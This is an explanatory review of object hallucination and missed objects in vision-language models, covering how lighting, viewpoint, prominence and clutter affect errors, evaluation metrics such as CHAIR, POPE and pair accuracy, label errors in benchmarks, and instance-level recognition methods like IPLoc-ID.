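# Object hallucination in vision-language models under changes of lighting, viewpoint, prominence and clutter

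## Object hallucination, missed objects and visual shift

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about them and tell robots what is in front of them. All of these uses require the model to identify correctly whether a given object appears in an image. VLMs sometimes report objects that are not in the image, or answer that an object is absent when it is there. How often they make these errors depends partly on conditions that should not affect the answer, such as how well lit the object is or which side of it faces the camera.

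Suppose a user shows a model a clear photograph of a blue office chair, taken from the front, and a dim photograph of a crowded room, taken from behind the chair, then asks whether that chair is in the room. The chair is the target. The first photograph is the reference image, which identifies the target, and the second is the test image, in which the model must say whether the target appears. If the chair is visible in the test image and the model answers no, it has made a false denial. If the chair is absent and the model answers yes, it has made a false affirmation, even if the room contains a different office chair.

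The case is invented, but Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) report a similar one in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot and had it look for a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange traffic cone and a person. The robot took 256 images. A person could see the target in 63 of them, and the model missed it in 21 of those. It never falsely reported the target in the other 193. It missed the chair in 10 of 15 images and the cone in none of 16. This caution may come partly from the robot's rule of discarding any detection that the model reported with a confidence below 0.85, so some of the 21 misses could have been low-confidence detections. For difficult views of the chair, the model was also given an earlier, verified picture of the target next to the current view, but it accepted none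 of the 12 pairs in which the target was present.

### From image to answer

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector (also called a connector or merger) and a language model. Qwen3-VL, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes in detail, is a typical example.

The model first cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels. The vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers representing what the patch and its surroundings look like. The projector, a small two-layer network, then merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one and converts it into the format the language model uses for words. The result is called a visual token, and it corresponds to 32×32 pixels of the image. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens as height × width / (16 × 16 × 4) and reports that an image of 896×896 pixels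 becomes 784 tokens.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as a single composition:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image, σ is the text of the question, ψ is the vision encoder and CONN is the projector. The function φ turns the words into vectors, FLAT joins the visual and word vectors into one sequence, and LM is the language model that takes this sequence as input.

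*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most current VLMs the visual tokens come before the question in that sequence, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The question therefore cannot affect how the model encodes the picture. The model can select the visual tokens relevant to a chair only when it processes the question.

The language model then gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score for being the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" depends only on the gap between their scores: P(yes)/P(no) = e^(z_yes − z_no), where z is the score. If the model always picks the most likely token and the choice is between these two, it answers "no" whenever z_no is larger, even slightly. There is no separate check on whether the object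 is visible. Anything that changes the two scores can change the answer, including the wording of the question and what the model learned in training about which objects belong in offices.

### Where a small or dark object can drop out

Some of the loss happens before the model receives the image. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of indoor scenes at five levels of darkness, separates two effects of low light. Fewer photons reach the sensor, which weakens the signal, and the sensor's own noise then makes up more of what is left. The darkest setting lowers the exposure by nine stops, dividing the light by 2⁹, or 512. After the usual brightness encoding, a pure white pixel (255) comes out at about 15, which leaves about sixteen levels of brightness for the whole room. A dark chair may then differ from the wall behind it by less than one level, in which case no later step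 can recover its outline.

Dividing an image into patches makes small objects harder to represent. In an image of 896×896 pixels, a chair 96 pixels tall and 64 wide covers the area of six visual tokens out of 784, and unless it lines up with the grid, its tokens also encode parts of the floor and wall. Smaller patches seem to help. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared two encoders of nearly equal size in a captioning model, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 17.9% with 32-pixel patches to 14.7% with 16-pixel ones. This is only indirect evidence about small objects, since the measure counts invented objects and not missed ones.

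The number of visual tokens has a similar effect. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models of the QwenVL and InternVL families on questions about high-resolution images and fitted the error rate L with the formula

L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language model, R the number of visual tokens, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. The last term shrinks as R grows, while e∞ is the error that remains however large N and R become. A larger input image helps through this term only if the model turns it into more tokens. The QwenVL models do so, whereas the token count of the InternVL models changes little.

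It is less clear whether much information is lost at the projector. Li, Tang and colleagues trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projector's output, and found that the patches it rebuilt badly tended to be where the VLM made mistakes. Some loss is expected in one of their models, Idefics2, because it compresses 576 patch vectors into 64. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found little loss at the projector using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether the answer can be read from them. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, probes identified dog breeds and bird species with 92.1% accuracy after the encoder, 88.0% after the projector and only 30.0% at the output of the language model. This suggests that most of the loss happens after the projector. But the model was asked about the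 central object in each picture, so the result may not hold for less prominent objects, such as a chair in a dark corner.

A model can also answer that an object is absent even though it has encoded it. In an example from *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a person was holding a small spoon. The model answered that there was no spoon, although the parts of the network that track object locations were focused on the right spot. Veikherman and colleagues estimated that the evidence for the right answer was present but unused in 70.0% of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 84.4% of those of LLaVA-1.6-7B. Their questions asked about an object's colour, material or shape, not its presence, so the percentages may not hold when a model wrongly answers that an object is absent. Even so, they make it risky to infer from a wrong "no" that the encoder missed the object.

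### What "object hallucination" covers

The term "object hallucination" comes from image captioning. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used it for objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. In one of their examples, a model described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions on their main test set had such an error, depending on the model. They acknowledged that missing a salient object is also a failure, but set it aside because captions are summaries, and nobody expects a summary to list everything. This was reasonable, since leaving an object out of a caption does not imply that the object is absent.

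Dai and colleagues applied the idea to the larger pre-trained models of 2022, in which roughly one in ten generated sentences still contained a hallucinated object. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied it to VLMs built on large language models and changed the format of the test. Its method, POPE, asks the model yes/no questions, such as whether there is a car in the image. The old reason for not counting missed objects no longer holds in this format, because "no" is a claim about the image and can be false.

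Papers still define object hallucination differently. *OmniHallu* (2026) keeps to the strict sense and defines it as "non-existent entities introduced". *HalluScope* (2026) adopts a taxonomy that counts mistakes about an object's presence, absence or category, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that other recent work extends "hallucination" to attributes, to relations between objects or to any inaccuracy. Si and colleagues call reporting an absent object a fabrication hallucination and missing a present one an omission hallucination. The strict sense, which covers only false affirmations, seems the most useful, because using one word for both errors hides which one a model is making.

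Hallucinated and missed objects still have to be studied together, because a model can avoid every hallucination by always answering no, or every miss by always answering yes. Real models have come close to both extremes. When Li, Du and colleagues tested the original LLaVA on questions about objects, half of them absent objects chosen at random, it answered yes 95% of the time. It confirmed 99.8% of the objects that were present, which implies that it also confirmed about nine in ten of those that were absent. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B mostly erred the other way at the darkest level of DarkQA, with 4.96% false affirmations and 89.36% false denials. A study that counted only hallucinations would rate its performance in the dark as very good.

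Remedies can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Si and colleagues tested a method that compares the model's scores for the real image with its scores for a distorted copy. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced false denials but increased false affirmations. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its method for filtering out unsupported objects carries the opposite risk of rejecting objects that are present, and lists a small or partly hidden knife among the difficult cases.

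### Four kinds of visual shift

A visual shift is a difference between images in lighting, viewpoint, prominence or clutter that leaves the target's identity unchanged. Lighting changes when the same chair appears in one image at noon and in another by a desk lamp. Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera captures the target. It changes if the reference image shows the chair from the front and the test image shows it from behind, with the seat hidden. Prominence is how much the target stands out through its size, position and contrast. It drops if the chair moves from the middle of the frame to a corner and shrinks to a few dozen pixels. Clutter consists of other objects and background detail that compete with the target. It increases if the chair stays in the same place and light but desks, coats and cardboard boxes now surround it.

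Changes in lighting, viewpoint, prominence and clutter tend to occur together in ordinary photographs, as all four do in the dim picture of the crowded room. They also affect one another. Stepping back from the chair makes it look smaller and brings more furniture into the frame, and darkness reduces its contrast, which is part of its prominence. An experimenter has to hold the other changes constant to attribute an error to one of them. Park and colleagues do this by darkening copies of the same frame. Shrote and colleagues' robot study doesn't isolate the changes, because each new position altered the target's angle, apparent size and visibility at once.

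In all four cases, the right answer should stay the same. Veikherman and colleagues build this condition into their method, which makes an object easier to notice (by drawing a box around it) or harder (by blurring or partly covering it) without changing the right answer. The condition holds only while the object can still be seen. Covering the chair completely changes the right answer to no, even though the chair is still in the room, so Shrote and colleagues scored their first experiment by what a person could see in each image. Darkness can also hide objects. In a separate test with open-ended questions, Park and colleagues found that people's scores fell from 85.1% in good light to 50.7% at the second-darkest level, while GPT-4o's fell less, from 75.0% to 66.8%. Some of the false denials at the darkest level may therefore involve objects that a person could not have seen either.

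Visual shifts, such as the dimming of an office at dusk, differ from adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately searches for changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that will make a particular model fail. Li, Du and colleagues use "adversarial" in another sense. They leave the image unchanged and ask about absent objects that often accompany the objects in it, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

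Removing the chair, or replacing it with a different one, is not a visual shift either, because the correct answer changes from yes to no. A model that still answers yes after such a change is wrong, even if its answers look consistent. A robot that returns to a room has to handle both kinds of change at once. Xie, Li and Meng (2026) study this task in *Is It Still There?*, which tests whether VLMs can tell which objects someone has added, removed or moved between visits when the viewpoint and lighting also differ. They found that VLMs could recognise what each frame showed, and failed mainly because they could not match an object's location in one set of images to the same place in the other.

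## How the errors are measured

Researchers test for these errors in two main ways. They either let a model describe an image freely and check each object it mentions, or ask it whether a particular object is there. Free descriptions are closer to what users read, but direct questions are better at revealing when a model says a visible object isn't there.

### Checking captions with CHAIR

The standard measure for descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in their 2018 study. It has one version that counts objects and one that counts captions:

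CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose a model writes ten captions that mention 40 objects in total, and two of the captions each include one object that is not in the image. CHAIR_i is then 2/40, or 5%, and CHAIR_s is 2/10, or 20%.

Checking a caption requires a list of what the image contains. Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO (or COCO), a collection of everyday photographs for which human annotators marked objects of 80 kinds and wrote captions. They combined the marked objects with those mentioned in the human captions, because using either source alone overstated the hallucination rate.

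CHAIR also depends on how much the model writes. Li, Du and colleagues gave the original LLaVA two instructions that mean nearly the same thing. When they asked for a short caption, 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for a brief description, the captions were about 40% longer and the figure was 62.7%. The change in wording also reversed the order of two models on CHAIR_i. LLaVA was slightly ahead of MultiModal-GPT under the first instruction and slightly behind under the second. The model with the lowest rates, InstructBLIP, also wrote by far the shortest captions. A model can therefore improve its score by mentioning fewer objects, because CHAIR does not penalize omissions.

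### Asking yes/no questions with POPE

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the yes/no test by Li, Du and colleagues, avoids the problem of caption length. It asks six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so the right answer is yes for half of the 3,000 questions.

The test has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them by chance from the COCO categories missing from the image. The popular version uses the missing categories that are most common in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that often appear with the objects in the image. For a photograph of a laptop on a desk, the absent object might be a giraffe in the random version, a person in the popular version and a keyboard in the adversarial version.

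The questions about present objects are the same in every version, so any real difference in accuracy comes from the model saying that absent objects are present. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial one, while the share of present objects it confirmed stayed between 93% and 94%. The drop came from the model more often confirming absent objects that were common or that fitted the scene.

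A model's answers to yes/no questions may not match what it includes in its own descriptions. Li, Du and colleagues checked this by comparing the answers with the models' captions. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects mentioned in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 961 of 1,034, so it answered no for about 7% of the objects it had described.

### Precision, recall, F1 and yes rate

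Each answer to a yes/no question falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a yes for a present object, and a true negative (TN) is a no for an absent one. A false positive (FP) is a false affirmation, and a false negative (FN) is a false denial. The usual scores are:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

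yes rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that it confirms. The false denial rate is 1 − recall. The false affirmation rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of absent objects that the model says are present.

On a test with 100 images that contain the target and 100 that do not, a model that always says yes gets 100 true positives and 100 false positives. Its accuracy is 50%, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 2/3. A more cautious model that confirms 50 of the 100 present targets and never reports an absent one has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 100 / (100 + 0 + 50), which is also 2/3. The F1 scores match even though only the second model's answers show that it uses the images. F1 leaves out true negatives, so correctly rejecting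 the 100 absent targets does not directly raise the second model's score.

MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, and still had an F1 of 66.67%, with 50.00% accuracy and 100% recall. Li, Du and colleagues used F1 as their main score, but they also reported the yes rate, which makes the problem easy to see.

The same problem weakens one of their arguments for POPE. They asked LLaVA the question in four wordings and found that its F1 varied much less than its CHAIR_i score across four caption instructions (a standard deviation of 0.78 against 3.22). But LLaVA said yes to nearly everything, and a model that always says yes has the same F1 whatever the wording. POPE may well be more stable than CHAIR, but a model with more balanced answers would have tested this better.

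Accuracy can mislead as well, especially when most images lack the target. In Shrote and colleagues' robot trial, the model's accuracy was 91.8%, although it missed a third of the visible targets. A model that always answered no would have scored 75.4%.

Precision also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model confirms 90% of present objects and 10% of absent ones. With 100 of each, its precision is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. With 100 present and 300 absent objects, the same model's precision is 90 / (90 + 30), or 75%. The false affirmation and false denial rates do not depend on the mix, so the most informative simple report gives both separately.

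### Pairs and quadruplets

Another way to expose a model that always gives the same answer is to score opposite cases together. Each image that contains the target goes with one that does not, ideally the same room with and without the chair, and the question is the same for both. The model gets credit only if both answers are right:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

In the test with 200 images, the model that always answers yes gets one image in every pair wrong, so its pair accuracy is 0%. A model that always answers no also scores 0%. The cautious model from the same example scores 50%. A model that guesses yes or no at random with equal probability gets both images right with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. A score well below 25% therefore suggests that the model isn't guessing at random. Most likely, it tends to give the same answer to both images.

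A quadruplet extends this to visual shifts. It can consist of the office with and without the chair, each photographed at noon and at dusk. The model gets credit only if all four answers are right, so guessing yes or no at random succeeds with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. A quadruplet can also combine two images with two questions, which gives the same chance level.

Pair and quadruplet accuracy fall well below ordinary accuracy even for good models. If a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of image and its errors are independent, its pair accuracy is 81% and its quadruplet accuracy about 66%. These scores are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary accuracy. They also don't show which answer was wrong, so the two error rates are still needed.

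Half of POPE's answers are yes and half are no, but it does not have pairs of this kind. Its questions about an image concern different objects. A model could correctly confirm a car and reject a giraffe just because cars are common in photographs. Getting both answers right this way is much harder when the questions are about the same car in two similar street scenes, one with the car and one without.

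### Consistency across variants

Some robustness tests have many variants of each image and no images without the target. The same object may appear in the centre, in a corner and at the edge, and the aim is to find out how much the model's performance changes. One common formula for consistency is one minus the standard deviation of the scores:

C = 1 − √[(1/N) Σ (M_v − M̄)²]

Here N is the number of variants, M_v is the model's score on variant v, and M̄ is its average score. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in V2R-Bench, which varies the position, size, orientation and surroundings of objects.

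The formula measures how much the score varies, not how high it is. A model has a consistency of 1 if it is right on every variant or wrong on every variant. If each answer scores 0 or 1 and a share p is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Accuracies of 5% and 95% therefore both give a consistency of 0.78, and the lowest possible value, 0.5, occurs at an accuracy of 50%.

A consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it, as the V2R-Bench results from April 2025 show. When objects changed position, Qwen-VL named them correctly only 3.7% of the time but had an aggregate robustness score of 91.3. When orientation changed, Phi3-Vision scored a perfect 100 with an accuracy of 1.8%. The aggregate score also includes the similarity of the model's answers across variants and a rating by a language model. Including similarity does not solve the problem, because a model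 that repeats the same wrong answer has perfectly similar answers.

A stricter approach is to give credit only if the model is right on every variant. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 recent models from the leading companies. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some of them with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

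The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family of questions counted only if the model answered every question correctly in every repeated run, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer. All five could solve every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they seem to have the ability but not to apply it reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

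These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The visual questions also cover skills such as counting and naming colours, and changing the objects in a question can change its right answer, which a visual shift never does. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail to find an object in poor light. They do show that even the best models of late 2026 can score nearly perfectly on single tries and still fail on closely related questions.

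### Wrong labels and easy questions

All of these scores assume that the list of objects in each image is correct. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked this for POPE by having two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For those whose official answer was no, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Some of the wrong yes answers came from lookalikes, such as a scooter that COCO annotators had labeled a motorcycle, or parsley they had labeled broccoli.

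The objects wrongly labelled as absent were mostly hard to see, including people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. This is a particular problem for studying prominence and clutter. If a model correctly reports a partly hidden chair that the annotators missed, POPE counts the answer as a hallucination.

Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 of 17 models on the old labels but fell to tenth on the new ones, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model answered yes more often (54.0% of the time, against 43.7%), which had raised its score where the old label was wrongly yes. The larger model's false denial rate fell from 16.9% to 6.6%, because many of its apparent false denials turned out to be correct or to concern ambiguous cases. On the random version,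 the number of false affirmations roughly doubled for most models, because their answers had matched the annotators' mistakes.

Results from newer systems are similar. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that accepts a model's answer after a single view of the image if the answer seems reliable enough. On POPE, 234 of the accepted answers were wrong according to the original labels. Under the new labels, 137 of these were correct, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. At this level of performance, most of the errors counted on POPE are annotators' mistakes, so small improvements on the original labels mean very little.

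Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* that POPE's absent objects have become too easy to reject. Correct labels would not solve this problem, because POPE chooses these objects from statistics about the dataset and ignores what the rest of the image looks like. Their benchmark, HOPE, finds the absent objects that best fit each image using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a phrase match. On 2,000 images with six present and six absent objects each, the precision of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 86.8% with POPE's adversarial method to 81.4% with HOPE, and its false affirmation rate rose from about 11% to about 16%.

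HOPE's most dramatic result is less convincing. When Xie, Xiao and colleagues combined the absent objects from three selection methods, the same model's precision dropped to 67.8%. But combining the methods also appears to add many more absent objects per image, which lowers precision even if none of them is harder to reject. The reported scores imply about 2.0 false affirmations per image in the combined test, compared with 2.3 for the three separate tests added together. Also, some of the objects chosen as absent because they fit the image well may actually be in it. Neuhaus and Hein found wrong "no" labels in 0.3% of POPE's random questions, but in 2.6% of the popular and 2.2% of the adversarial ones.

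HOPE also includes questions that falsely describe an object in the image, such as asking about a red car when the only car is blue. The precision of six models was on average 16.3 percentage points lower on these questions than on POPE's adversarial version. A wrong yes is not strictly an object hallucination, because the image contains a car, but it resembles the mistake of confirming the blue office chair after seeing a different chair. POPE cannot detect that mistake because its questions are about whole categories.

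### Mentions that are not claims and objects with the wrong name

Captions cause a further difficulty because they can mention an object without claiming that it is there. "A bench for people to sit on" does not imply that anyone is in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 mentions of objects from the captions of five VLMs and identified four kinds that make no such claim. The caption may say what something is for, as with the bench, describe a picture of the object, say that the object is absent, or mention it only as a possibility. CHAIR counted between 46% and 54% of these mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. THRONE, a newer measure that uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies the object's presence, did no better, counting 48% to 55% as hallucinations.

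Counting mentions that make no claim as hallucinations mattered little when models hallucinated often. In the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1.3% of mentions made no claim, and 28.2% of the actual claims were false. For LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, a 2026 model, the figures were 4.4% and 5.7%. We can combine these figures with CHAIR's error rates to estimate how many of the false claims and mentions without a claim that CHAIR counts as hallucinations are mentions without a claim. The share is about 2% for the older model and more than a third for the newer one. This estimate is rough, because the error rates come from a sample with extra examples of the rarer kinds of mention. Still, a developer could noticeably improve a recent model's CHAIR score by training it to write "possibly a remote control" less often, without making it any better at recognising objects.

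A model's false claim may misname a real object or report something for which the image contains no evidence. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these two errors in *EyeQ*. They photographed the eyes of ten people with a smartphone and asked VLMs to identify the surroundings from the reflections on the cornea. Two researchers then reviewed all 433 false positives from one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash. In 293 cases (67.7%), they found a real object that the model had misnamed. In the other 140 (32.3%), they found nothing in the image that could explain the answer.

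Many of the misnamed objects were bright or rectangular. In the kitchen, the model reported a monitor in 86% of trials, usually because it mistook a window or the lit interior of an open fridge for one. In the office, it often mistook the monitor for a window. It also reported objects with no visible basis, including 23 keyboards in the kitchen. Telling the model in one sentence what kind of place it was looking at cut the average number of false positives in the kitchen from 3.7 to 1.0 per trial and raised the number of correctly identified objects from 1.4 to 2.5.

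The two-thirds share may not apply to ordinary photographs. Corneal reflections are tiny, dark and distorted, so almost any bright patch in them could be mistaken for an object. But the distinction is useful for any false affirmation. A model that reports the blue office chair because it detected another chair has confused a real object with the target, while a model that reports the chair in an empty corridor has invented it. Both errors count as false positives, but better recognition of detail might prevent only the first.

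## Recognising one particular object from a reference image

A model can answer "is there a chair in this room?" with only category-level recognition, the ability to recognise what kind of thing an object is. "Is this chair in the room?" requires instance-level recognition, because the right answer is no if the room contains only a different chair, even one of the same make and colour. A model that uses only category-level recognition to answer the second question will do well on images that contain the target. It will fail on in-class negatives, which are test images that contain a different object of the target's kind but not the target.

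VLMs mostly learn to recognise kinds of object rather than particular ones. *Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the training data, which consist largely of generic concepts such as "person", "dog" and "bicycle". *ReCoG* (2026) still describes VLMs as able to recognise a dog but not the user's own dog. No model could pick out a particular dog without having seen it, so models should be judged on how well they do once they have a reference image.

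### When an image can settle identity

Suppose the target is a white mug, and a model must say whether the mug in a test image is the target or another from the same production run. The image contains enough information to tell if the target has a chip in its rim and that part of the rim faces the camera. If the chip faces away, or neither mug has any mark, photographs of the two mugs in the same place could match in every pixel, although the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get one of them wrong, so its pair accuracy on such cases is zero however good its vision is. Only information from outside the image can help, such as a video that follows the mug without a break.

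Painting the blue office chair red creates the opposite problem. Its most obvious feature has changed, but it is still the same chair, so a model that relies on colour will wrongly answer no. A bent armrest or a tear in the seat may still identify the chair. Without such a mark, the image doesn't show whether this is the old chair or another red one. Repainting is not a visual shift in the sense used here, because it changes the chair itself, not just the conditions in which the camera sees it.

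The same dog years later is an intermediate case. Its size, proportions and coat may all have changed, but a white patch on the chest may have lasted. If the dog is plain black, even its owner may be unable to tell whether a photograph of a puppy and one of a ten-year-old dog show the same animal. The most accurate answer is then "I can't tell", which a yes/no test doesn't allow.

Models also make mistakes when the image does show enough to identify the object. In *MyVLM*, Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues showed GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, a picture of a target object and asked whether it appeared in new images. The model recognised targets in new settings, but it also accepted a cup with a blue eye design that was not the target. The two cups looked different, but the same description fitted both. The researchers suggest that the model relied on a verbal description of the target even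 though it had a picture. Their handful of illustrated examples shows that the mistake occurs, but not how often.

### A box or a rejection

Nakamura and Hong (2026), in *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference with Vision-Language Models*, define a task that tests instance-level recognition directly. The model receives N reference images, each with a box around the target and a label such as "cat", followed by a test image with the same label. If the target is in the test image, the model must give the coordinates of a box around it. If not, it must reject the image. The input and the ideal output are:

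x = {(I₁, ℓ, B₁), …, (I_N, ℓ, B_N)}, I_t, ℓ

f*(x) = B_t if δ(x) = 1, and ∅ if δ(x) = 0

Here I₁ to I_N are the reference images, B₁ to B_N their boxes, ℓ is the label and I_t the test image. The value of δ(x) is 1 if the test image contains the target and 0 otherwise, B_t is the correct box, and ∅ stands for rejection. The reference boxes show which object the user means, since a photograph of a desk, for example, may contain several. The output box shows which object the model took for the target, which a "yes" alone would not show. A robot that compares a stored picture of a chair with its current view faces much the same task.

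An earlier method, IPLoc, covers only cases where the target is present. Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples*, trained VLMs on frames from video-tracking datasets, which mark the same object with a box in frame after frame. They chose frames far apart in each video so that the object's position, rotation, lighting and background would vary. They also added training examples with invented names, such as "Elizabeth" for an airplane, so that the model had to use the reference images and could not rely on what it already knew about airplanes. The model needs no further training at test time. It receives several examples, each with an image, a name and a box, followed by a final image and name, and predicts the box for that image.

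IPLoc chooses this box with the rule

B = argmax p(b | x), for b in 𝓑

where 𝓑 is the set of possible boxes. Some box always has the highest probability, even if none of them contains the target. Rejection is not in 𝓑, so the method has no correct output for a negative image and must make a false affirmation on every one. A larger model or a sharper image would not change this. In practice the network writes text and can occasionally fail to produce a valid box, but it has had no training in when to do so.

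Doveh and colleagues sometimes describe the goal as finding the same object and sometimes as finding an object of the same type. The difference has little effect when every test image contains the target and no other object of its type, because a model that finds any airplane will then find the right one. Telling the two abilities apart requires negative images.

### Checking the candidate

IPLoc-ID, the method that Nakamura and Hong propose, keeps the box but treats it as a candidate. The model first writes the coordinates of the object most likely to be the target. A fixed question follows: "Do all these boxes have the same object?" Nakamura and Hong call this a self-posed query, because it is part of the model's own output, but its wording never changes. The model then answers yes or no, and a simple program returns the box after a yes and a rejection after a no. The probability of the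 whole output is

p(B, Q, A | x) = p(B | x) · p(Q | x, B) · p(A | x, B, Q)

where B is the box, Q the question and A the answer. Since the question is fixed, the middle factor is 1. The last factor is what IPLoc lacks. The answer comes after the box, so it can depend on the particular object the model has picked out.

The training set has 700 positive and 700 negative images from LaSOT, a tracking dataset with about 70 classes and several videos of different objects in each. Every negative shows a different object of the same class as the reference. If the reference images show one cat, the negative shows another cat from another video, so finding a cat is not enough to answer correctly. The model must still put a box around the second cat, as the most plausible candidate, and then answer no.

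Choosing a candidate first seems to help more with placing the box than with deciding whether the target is there. Nakamura and Hong compared IPLoc-ID with a simpler version that either gives a box or writes "Not found." With Qwen3-VL-8B and one reference image, the simpler version had a better F1 on LaSOT (0.955 against 0.924) but placed its boxes less accurately. Their average overlap with the correct box (the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together) was 0.595 against 0.637. Training a model first to place boxes and then to answer the question also worked badly, because the model lost much of its ability to place boxes during the second stage.

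### Results with in-class negatives

Nakamura and Hong tested the methods on LaSOT classes held out of training (140 positive and 140 negative images) and on VastTrack, a dataset they had not used for training (400 of each). All the negatives were again in-class. The prompted models in the table are ordinary Qwen3-VL models that received written instructions but no training for the task.

| Model and method | LaSOT F1, 1 reference | LaSOT F1, 8 references | VastTrack F1, 1 reference | VastTrack F1, 8 references |
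|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.706 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, IPLoc | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, IPLoc-ID | 0.924 | 0.993 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | 0.835 | 0.927 | 0.379 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, IPLoc | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, IPLoc-ID | 0.950 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted | 0.866 | 0.935 | 0.802 | 0.726 |
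| Qwen3-VL-235B, IPLoc | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, IPLoc-ID | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.982 |

IPLoc has an F1 score of about 0.667 everywhere, the same as any model that always answers yes on a balanced test. IPLoc-ID scores far higher, and it improves with more reference images. For the 8B model on LaSOT, an F1 of 0.924 corresponds to roughly 20 to 23 wrong answers on the 280 images, and 0.993 to about two. The F1 scores don't show how many of these errors were false affirmations and how many false denials.

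The prompted models are less predictable. Using eight references instead of one raised the 32B model's F1 on VastTrack from 0.379 to 0.918 but lowered the 235B model's from 0.802 to 0.726. On a balanced test, an F1 of 0.379 means that the 32B model rejected more than half of the images that contained the target, however it answered on the rest. Some of these rejections may just be badly formatted answers, because the scoring program counts any output without a valid box as a no. The instructions also put the prompted models at a slight disadvantage. Nakamura and Hong tried four versions of them and chose one that gave the best boxes for the Qwen models. Another version would have raised F1 on LaSOT with one reference from 0.746 to 0.800 for the 8B model and from 0.835 to 0.875 for the 32B model, but IPLoc-ID would still have been clearly ahead.

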